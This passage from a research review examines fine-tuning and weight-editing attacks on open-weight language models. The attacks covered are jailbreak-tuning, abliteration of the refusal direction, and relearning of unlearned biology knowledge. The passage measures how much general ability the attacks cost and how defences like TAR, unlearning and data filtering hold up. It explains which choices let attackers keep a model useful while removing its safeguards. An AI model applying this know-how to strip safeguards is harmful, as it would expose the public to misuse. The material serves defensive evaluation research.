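The experiments tested FINCH on two models and three tasks: following instructions in Galician, answering chemistry questions, and learning facts about 200 fictional authors. Across the six combinations, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average scores on four general benchmarks by a total of 61.9 points, or about 10 points per combination. With FINCH, the total drop was 3.9 points.

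The fictional authors are the most informative case because no model could have learned the facts about them before fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change, in points, on the general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
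| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small constant-scale steps | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Uniform weight penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Training with smaller steps prevented most of the forgetting but also much of the learning. Methods that reduce the influence of hard-to-predict words, which carry the names and details the model has to learn, did worse. After training with one of them, Qwen3-4B scored 53.8% on the new facts, hardly better than before.

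The benchmark averages miss some of the damage. FINCH lowered Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the model's stated confidence became a noticeably worse guide to whether it was right. A standard measure of that error worsened by about 9 points with FINCH and about 15 with ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore keep its benchmark scores and still become less trustworthy, which could matter to someone relying on its advice.

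### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After further pretraining on computer code, models scored 0.617 on tests of their earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, but that it forgot more at high learning rates.

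Some recent results fit the original finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was about 20 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy across the tasks was lower with LoRA (59.5%) than with full fine-tuning (64.5%), because the LoRA models had learned less to begin with.

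*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers a good explanation for much of the disagreement. It reproduced the 2024 pattern on GPT-2 when it ran each method only at the learning rate best for the new task. When it compared a range of learning rates, it always found a version of full fine-tuning that learned more than LoRA and forgot less. In the Brazilian study, too, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, with the largest gap in instruction following.

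LoRA may still cause the least forgetting among methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of twelve settings. But the 15.4-point loss that Riemer's team measured also came from LoRA, so it offers little protection if the rest of the training is careless.

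### Reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained the same models both ways and measured the average change on tasks outside the training:

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain / loss elsewhere |
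|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

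All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement. The losses reflect safety as well as general ability, because two of the tasks outside the training are safety tests. An attacker would count a lower score on those as a success.

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Forgetting depended instead on whether the model trained on its own current answers. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

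Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network.

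In the image network, the distance the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, even when the measure gave more importance to weights that the old task relied on, suggesting that distance alone is a poor guide to damage. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the network on correct labels chosen to change its outputs as little as possible. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage thus seems to come from the answers a model learns, and supervised training can share it. However, Chen's team found that the link between forgetting and KL divergence did not always hold in their experiments.

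### What carries over to attacks

An attacker can use any of these remedies, because the methods are public, web text is free, and changing the learning rate requires no extra data. The largest losses in these studies came from training that included no measures to preserve old abilities, so a defender should not assume that a careful attacker's model would lose as much.

How well the remedies would work in an attack depends partly on the attack's purpose. If the purpose is to remove refusals, the KL penalty that Riemer's team used would hinder the attacker by pulling the model back towards refusing. Reinforcement learning suits refusal removal better than teaching facts that the model never learned, because it strengthens answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If the model cannot produce a correct answer, there is nothing to reward.

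Knowledge recovery is also a larger task than most of those tested here. A model learning about 200 fictional authors needs far fewer new facts than one learning a technical subject, and the questions don't test whether it can use those facts to solve problems. Kotha and Liang's results suggest that replay could help most with material that was absent from pretraining, but their experiments used ordinary subjects. Experiments that mix general text into attacks on hazardous knowledge provide more direct evidence.

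All these studies also used models without defences against further training. Replay and small steps may work less well on a model protected by a defence such as SEAM, which makes harmful training conflict with general ability.

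## Tests of attacks on models trained to refuse

Attackers can usually remove a model's refusals without doing much damage to its other abilities if they try several versions of an attack and discard the ones that do. The broadest evidence comes from TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' benchmark for comparing attacks on open-weight models.

### What TamperBench tested

The 21 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some are assistants and others are base models, which have had only pretraining. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

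Six of the nine attack types train the model on harmful examples. These are full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in a second language, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to comply when a request comes with a particular cue or framing. Two others train on harmless text, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when no harm is intended. The last changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

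For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the team ran 40 versions with different training settings. Software used earlier results to choose later settings, optimizing only for the StrongREJECT score. Afterwards, the team discarded every version whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by more than 10% of its starting value and kept the most harmful remaining version.

Within that limit, every model reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7–8 billion parameters reached 0.86–0.90. One of these, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro under full fine-tuning when the team ignored side effects. To stay within the limit, it had to score at least about 53% after an attack, and at least one version of an attack met this requirement while making the model highly harmful.

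The 41-point loss therefore came from how one attack was run, and removing refusals did not require it. A defender who looked only at the most harmful version of full fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that the attack has to severely damage the model, when an attacker who saw the results would pick a different version.

TamperBench probably understates how much ability a careful attacker could preserve. The search included no measures to protect general ability, and the jailbreak-tuning attacks trained only on harmful examples, with no general text mixed in. Sampling error has the opposite effect, because with 560 questions, a version that really lost slightly more than 10% could pass the limit by chance. Choosing the most harmful passing version from 40 attempts makes this more likely.

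One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so restricting how the weights could change made little difference. Training on harmless text also raised harmfulness with minimal loss of ability, so a model that still does well on general tests may have lost some of its safeguards even if nobody meant to attack it.

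Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models. After harmful training with LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Larger models seem no harder to attack.

The smallest models looked a little safer after an attack. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. A low harmfulness score can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than effective safeguards, and a model damaged by an attack might look well defended for the same reason.

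### How much a 10% limit means

The team chose the 10% limit as a practical safeguard and did not base it on what a particular attacker would need. When it relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. For at least those two models, the 10% limit had excluded more harmful versions, so an attacker who could tolerate more damage would benefit. The benefit would be modest, though, because every model had already passed 0.74 for harmfulness under the 10% limit.

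Larger increases in harmfulness tended to come with larger losses of general ability, but the relationship was loose. Across 48 pairings of models and attacks, the change in harmfulness (StrongREJECT) and the change in general ability (MMLU-Pro) had a rank correlation of −0.39. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that a larger increase in harmfulness always came with a larger loss of ability.

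The effect of a relative limit also depends on a model's starting score. For Qwen3-8B, the limit allows a fall of about six points, or 12% of its score above the guessing level. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at only 18%, so the limit allows a fall of less than two points. That is about ten questions in the team's sample, which is too few to measure reliably. It is also roughly a quarter of what the model scores above guessing, so staying within the limit doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its remaining ability.

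The limit applies only to MMLU-Pro, so its usefulness depends on how closely other abilities track MMLU-Pro scores. Those scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48 pairings, and in these 28, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and harder coding usually fell by at least 10% too. Scores on simple programming tasks and on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, tended to move in the same direction but by less.

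Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, showed no correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro. Someone who wanted help in a laboratory would care more about those skills than about the law and philosophy that MMLU-Pro also covers, and a limit on MMLU-Pro gives little information about whether an attack preserved or damaged them. Small models may already score so low on LAB-Bench that an attack can't lower their scores much. Hossain and colleagues suggest combining several ability tests, which would make the limit harder to satisfy by accident.

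### Refusal removal on other models

Studies of larger and commercial models also find that general ability mostly survives. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through commercial fine-tuning services. The strongest form of the attack produced near-maximum StrongREJECT scores. The team then tested four of the OpenAI models on 570 questions from MMLU, and three scored about as well as before the attack. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some ability under every type of fine-tuning the team tried, which suggests that fine-tuning in general caused the loss.

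Jailbreak-tuning usually made the models more harmful than training on plain harmful examples did, and it preserved MMLU scores at least as well. Some weaker variants, which had the model answer in a cipher or a less common language, seemed to lower the quality of its answers. Murphy and colleagues point out that StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or complete, and that MMLU doesn't measure harmful ability directly. The results show that the models kept their general knowledge and complied with harmful requests, but not how competent the harmful help was.

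Other attacks remove refusals without any fine-tuning. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's activations. An attacker can edit the weights to suppress that direction, a method called abliteration. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several versions of abliteration to older and newer releases of the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, then tested the models on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding.

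Some edited models still refused many harmful requests. In one pair of releases, the newer model's refusal rate after the same kind of edit was 37 points higher than its predecessor's. Young selected edited models whose shift in probabilities for the first word of an answer, measured by KL divergence, stayed within a set limit. This did not limit how much ability the models lost, perhaps because a model can begin an answer normally and go wrong later. An attacker using this check would still need to test the models' abilities directly.

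Such an edit can cause very little loss. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured MMLU before and after removing the refusal direction from six models with 8–32 billion parameters. Four scores rose slightly, one fell by 0.2 points, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Removing a random direction instead changed the other five scores by similarly small amounts and did not lower Qwen3-32B's. Each model was tested on 1,000 questions, so even the 2.1-point fall could be mostly noise.

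These results are consistent with those of the OpenAI team's attack on gpt-oss-120b, which used reinforcement learning to remove refusals and left general scores about the same. Training on harmful examples, reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights change a model in quite different ways, yet each can preserve most of its general ability. Refusal seems to be separable enough from other abilities that an attacker can remove it with little damage to them.

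### Whether a collapse counts for or against a defence

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score attacks differently. They test the model every 100 steps during an attack that lasts 500 steps, and at each point they calculate

resistance = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, so their benchmark measures knowledge recovery more than refusal. Capability is the average score on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC (school science questions). They define the total as the area under the resistance curve, but all the totals they report are below 1, so they evidently divided the area by the length of the attack, which gives an average over the attack.

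Suppose two models both start with a safety score of 0.75, which is what random guessing on WMDP-Bio would give, and a capability score of 0.60. In the first model, the attack destroys general ability without restoring the hazardous knowledge. In the second, it restores the knowledge and does not affect general ability.

| Point in the attack | First model (collapses) | Second model (recovers the knowledge) |
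|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |
| Halfway | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.23 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| End | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The averages are the same, but the attacks produced very different models. The first model does no better than guessing. The second answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly and has lost no general ability. Under a 10% limit on lost ability, only the second attack succeeds. Someone designing a collapse trap, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, would consider the first result a complete success.

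The limit is the better guide to what a malicious user could get from a released model, because the attacker wants hazardous and general ability together in one model. An average over the whole attack is also the wrong measure, since the attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the best one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that both safety and capability sometimes recovered partway through an attack, so testing only the final model could miss the most dangerous version.

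Their score makes more sense for judging how well a model withstands further training by people with legitimate aims. Some of the attacks used ordinary biology text, which a biologist might use to adapt the model for research, and a collapse would be a serious defect for that biologist. But a developer with this concern could learn more by training the model on harmless data and measuring the effect.

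TamperTest also has the merit of giving better scores to models that lose their safeguards more slowly. An attacker needs more fine-tuning to break a model that keeps its safeguards for 400 steps than one that loses them after 50, but a test of only the final models would score the two the same if they finished in the same state.

The rankings need some caution because eight of the eleven models are ordinary releases from which nobody had removed hazardous knowledge, so their scores depend heavily on their initial knowledge of biology. The best defended model, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained to withstand interference with its internal activations, scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.316. This comparison gives no real evidence that the defence helped, because the two use different base models, each test used only 100 questions, and changing one training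 setting moved the undefended model's score by about 0.02.

### The two costs of TAR

The model defended with TAR, a method that trains against simulated attacks, scored lowest in TamperTest. Its total score is 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text, but either would put it last. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144.

Both averages imply scores below the guessing level. The model got only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, while guessing would get 25%. It probably failed to give a usable answer much of the time. The high safety figure is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone, because a model that can't answer any questions will also fail the hazardous ones.

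Because TamperTest starts counting at step zero, the average capability reflects both the general ability lost when the developer adds TAR and any lost in the attack that follows. The loss from the attack affects only whoever trains the model on hazardous material.

TAR's training objective helps explain both. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe it, the developer first applies ordinary unlearning. Each later training step simulates a short fine-tuning attack, checks the attacked model, and adjusts the original weights to make the attack less successful. For hazardous knowledge, the aim is to minimize

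λ₁ × average of L_hazard(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_general(θ)

θ is the model's weights before the simulated attack, and attack(θ) is the weights afterwards. L_hazard is low when the attacked model remains as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text. L_general is low when the defended model still predicts general text well and processes it much as it did before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim matters.

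The general term is calculated on θ, not on attack(θ). The objective therefore rewards general ability in the released model, but not after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general ability was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. They also warn that legitimate users could end up with a poor model if hazardous material got into their training data.

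Training on harmless data does not always cause a loss of general ability. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

The loss of general ability before an attack is easier to establish. For the biology version, the team's own MMLU measurements, which leave out related subjects, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. A milder setting with a quarter of the weight on resisting attacks kept MMLU at 62.5%, about eight points above the final version, but attacks then brought WMDP-Bio to 39.9% on average, compared with 35.2% for the final version. In a separate version that protected refusals, conversation scores on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

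MMLU missed much of the damage. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a corrected release of the biology version on a wider set of tasks before any attack:

| Test | Undefended model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
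| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to basic biology questions. It also complied with more harmful requests than the undefended model (32% versus 22% on one test), so protecting one kind of knowledge had weakened its refusals elsewhere.

This fits the low MMLU-Pro score that Hossain and colleagues measured for the TAR model before any attack, about 0.18 compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. When they had a language model regrade the answers regardless of format, the TAR model's score rose only to 0.24. That is a gain of six percentage points, but the paper's main text attributes eight to format.

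TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. After attack, the defended model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. This improvement is real but small for a defence that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half.

Other defences reduced general ability by a similar amount but gave less protection. Hossain's team applied seven methods to three models each. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet harmfulness after the malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. The models often copied an answer from the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did as much damage as CTRL, so CTRL's way of preparing the data was not the cause.

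When the team tuned the defences' settings, general ability fell by less in five of six cases. With Booster, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 14. The tuned versions gave some protection against a weakened attack but almost none against a full-strength one.

TAR's reported resistance also depended partly on chance. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed and the third had recovered part of the knowledge. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

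Qi's team suspected that the failed attacks had broken the model. The gradients were extremely large at the start of those runs, and the loss jumped. When the team avoided this early instability, the attack consistently recovered the knowledge. If this explanation is right, some of TAR's apparent resistance came from the attacked model collapsing, which a more careful attacker could prevent.

In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a software fault that made their test attacks use the data in the same orders as training had. After fixing it, they found that TAR's resistance was consistent across runs for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied at 1,000. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from one random starting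 point and fail from another. An attacker with a copy of the weights can rerun a failed attack, so TAR's average score of 35.2% on WMDP-Bio over 26 attacks overstates its protection.

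## Tests of recovering hazardous knowledge that was removed or never learned

If longer attacks cause more forgetting, a model should lose more general ability when an attacker teaches it knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data than when an attacker restores knowledge that was unlearned. There are good measurements of how much training brings hazardous answers back, but few studies tested the same models' general ability afterwards. Researchers therefore still largely have to infer whether longer attacks cause a greater loss.

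### Relearning after unlearning

The strictest standard for unlearning is that the finished model should match one trained from the start without the hazardous material. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this true forgetting, and distinguish it from stopping a model from giving the answers and from weakening its internal representation of the knowledge. None of the families of methods in their survey, which runs to mid-2026, meets this standard. Gradient ascent, one of the most common methods, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. This moves the weights to new values rather than undoing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

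That would explain why the knowledge comes back so fast. The table shows four of the eight methods that Che and colleagues applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training that preserves performance on general text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction, and representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes them toward right angles with the original activations. All scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.25 on WMDP-Bio.

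| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after the strongest tampering attack | Share of the lost score regained | MT-Bench before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.71 | – | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.26 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |

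Models treated with the other four methods regained at least 84%. Only the TAR model resisted the attack, but its MT-Bench score was already close to the minimum of 0.1, so the attacker had little of value to recover.

Gradient difference had damaged the model's writing almost as badly as TAR had, yet fine-tuning restored most of the model's hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning may also have restored some fluency, in which case the collateral loss would be negative because the attack would have repaired damage done by the defence. Whether this happened is unknown, since the comparison includes general ability only for the unlearned models before the attack.

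Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Their method, LOCUS, finds the parts of the network that contribute most to hazardous answers and changes a small share of the weights there, mostly in directions that matter little for general text. To compare it with gradient ascent, they applied each method to Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 64.8% on WMDP-Bio, and then fine-tuned both resulting models on a small set of biology questions.

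| Fine-tuning steps | WMDP-Bio after gradient ascent | WMDP-Bio after LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

LOCUS slowed the recovery considerably but did not stop it. After 100 steps, the model had regained about three quarters of what it had lost. Results were similar for a Gemma model and a Phi model.

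Das and Roy also trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. It was right about 68% of the time after gradient ascent but only 31.5% after LOCUS, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The rapid relearning suggests that much of the knowledge remained after LOCUS in a form the classifier couldn't detect, even though the classifier test indicated that nearly all of it was gone.

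LOCUS also did less damage before the attack, lowering the model's MMLU score from 67.4% to 64.9%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 56.8%. The recovery results list only WMDP-Bio accuracy, so they don't show whether the extra steps needed against LOCUS reduced the model's general ability, though even a 100-step attack is short.

Recovering hazardous knowledge quickly makes a large loss of general ability less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even short training can do damage, as it did in the writing tasks of Riemer and colleagues.

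Unlearning can also raise or lower a model's abilities before anyone attacks it. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a form of representation misdirection to two models with 7 billion parameters, and MMLU scores fell by 2.5 points in one and 6 in the other. When they pushed the activations in a direction associated with truthfulness instead of a random one, scores on a test of common misconceptions rose by about 6 points. A study that measured an attack's side effects by comparison with the original model would mix these changes with those caused by the attack.

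### A study that measured retained knowledge

*POPS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what models knew before and after a recovery attack. The models handled both images and text, and the removed knowledge was private facts about invented people. The "retained" knowledge was facts about other people in the same benchmark, so the results are only a rough guide to how recovering hazardous knowledge would affect general ability.

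Before unlearning, the main model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, correctly answered 43.5% of the multiple-choice questions about the people it was meant to forget. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered this to 40.2%, and the attack raised it to 42.9%. The attack also raised accuracy on retained facts from 41.5% to 43.5%, and raised it slightly after unlearning with two other simple methods. For all three methods, the attack reversed some of the damage that unlearning had done to retained knowledge.

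Attacks on two removal methods designed for models that handle images lowered accuracy on retained facts. Accuracy fell from 44.3% to 41.3% with the method that removes selected neurons, and from 37.2% to 29.9% with the method that separates visual knowledge from textual knowledge. These attacks also recovered the most removed knowledge, 6.1 and 7.4 points. This fits the idea that larger changes to a model's knowledge do more damage elsewhere, but with so few cases the pattern is only suggestive. If TamperBench's limit of a 10% relative loss applied to retained facts, only the first attack would count as a success.

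Li and colleagues included a KL penalty in the attack to protect retained knowledge. When they strengthened the penalty and changed the length of training, retained accuracy rose from 43.47% to 43.7%, and accuracy on the removed facts fell from 42.9% to 42.8%. These changes are too small to support their claim of a controllable trade-off, because accuracy on the removed facts varied by about 0.2 points between repeated runs. The penalty's own effect is also unclear, since the length of training changed too. At most, the result suggests that the attack can protect retained knowledge without losing much accuracy on the removed facts.

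More aggressive unlearning resisted the attack, but only by also removing knowledge the model was meant to keep. With twice as much gradient ascent, accuracy on the removed facts was 32.2%, and the attack failed to raise it. Accuracy on the retained facts had already fallen to 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A model trained on filtered data is the standard that unlearning methods try to match. O'Brien and colleagues built several such models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strict filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A milder version used a small language model to check flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

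Filtering lowered accuracy from 43% to about 35% on WMDP-Bio questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Filtering had little effect on general ability. MMLU accuracy was 44.9% without filtering, 43.2% with the strict filter and 44.8% with the milder one.

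The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies used for comparison was 3,000 steps. Models of the same size protected only by circuit breaking stopped resisting far sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. General text can apparently restore access to knowledge that a model still has, but it can't supply facts that the model never saw.

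O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 fine-tuning steps are a large obstacle in themselves. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

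This protection seems to depend on the model needing precise facts. The team also attacked a smaller model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version. A model doesn't need rare facts to be willing to comply with a harmful request, so filtering protects much less against refusal removal.

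### The missing measurement

An attack of 10,000 steps is the kind that should cause the most forgetting, but the text and tables in O'Brien and colleagues' paper give no general-ability score for any model after the hazardous fine-tuning. The paper's claim that filtering leaves unrelated abilities intact refers to the models before an attack.

The nearest figure comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. To check whether the filtered models were simply unused to multiple-choice tests, the team fine-tuned two models on 36 million tokens of such questions. MMLU fell from 44.7% to 41.6% in the filtered model and from 45.7% to 43.6% in the unfiltered one, while accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose by 8–10 points. The filtered model's drop is a relative loss of 7%, most of what a 10% limit would allow. The hazardous fine-tuning used more than eight times as much text, so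 it could have done much more damage, but the loss doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of text, and the two kinds of text were very different.

The team did not measure general ability after the attack, so a low WMDP-Bio score could mean either that the model failed to learn the biology or that it became too damaged to answer. Such damage may be why some attacks on TAR failed. It is less likely here, because the same training restored hazardous knowledge in models of the same size and design that were protected by circuit breaking. A score on the non-biology part of MMLU, which the team had already used before the attack, would have shown which explanation was correct.

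These models may also forget less when attacked than heavily trained commercial models would, even ones whose developers filtered the data just as carefully. Their training used 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. Developers train some small commercial models on far more, and Marek and colleagues found that this can make it harder for a model to learn something new without forgetting.

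### Why general text did not help the attack

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing Wikipedia text into the hazardous material. They report in one sentence, without scores, that this did not improve the attacks. "Improve" presumably means a higher score on WMDP-Bio, since their attack results track biology knowledge.

General text didn't raise the score, which is some evidence that the models failed because they hadn't learned enough biology. If they had been failing because the narrow training was eroding skills they needed to answer the questions, general text should have helped preserve those skills and raised the score.

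This result is not evidence that replay fails to protect general ability. Suppose an attack brings WMDP-Bio to 38% and lowers the general score by 20%, and that replaying general text leaves WMDP-Bio at 38% but reduces the drop in the general score to 5%. By the team's measure, replay would have made no difference. Under a 10% limit on collateral loss, however, the attack would fail without replay and succeed with it, provided that 38% was enough for the attacker.

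The choice of replay text also matters. Wikipedia made up only about 7% of the data in the models' last stage of training, and the main stage used general web pages. Replaying the original web text, which is public, might have preserved more general ability. Kotha and Liang found that replay sped up learning when new material was scarce, but an attacker with 300 million tokens needs that help less.

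O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run the missing comparison by measuring general ability before and after the attack, with and without the original web text.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may be able to put the facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two defences covered different weaknesses.

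That combination failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. No defence they tested resisted both together.

Looking up facts could spare an attacker the long training most likely to cause forgetting. The fine-tuning would then only have to undo circuit breaking, which takes much less training. But the attacker would depend more on the model's ability to understand technical text and reason from it, so any damage to that ability would matter more. The test doesn't measure this ability well, because each abstract contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

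OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came closer to realistic work. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity challenges that required writing and running code. The biology scores rose, so the training can't have destroyed the abilities those tests required. The training also used reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting than supervised training in experiments on harmless tasks.

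The attacked model still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. These results show how capable the attacked model was, but only a comparison with gpt-oss before the attack could show what general ability it had lost. The stable general scores that Wallace's team reported were measured after fine-tuning that only removed refusals.

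### The limits of testing facts

WMDP-Bio scores can rise without the model learning anything true. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect the biology vocabulary in the documents helped the models find shortcuts in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery after an attack could have the same cause.

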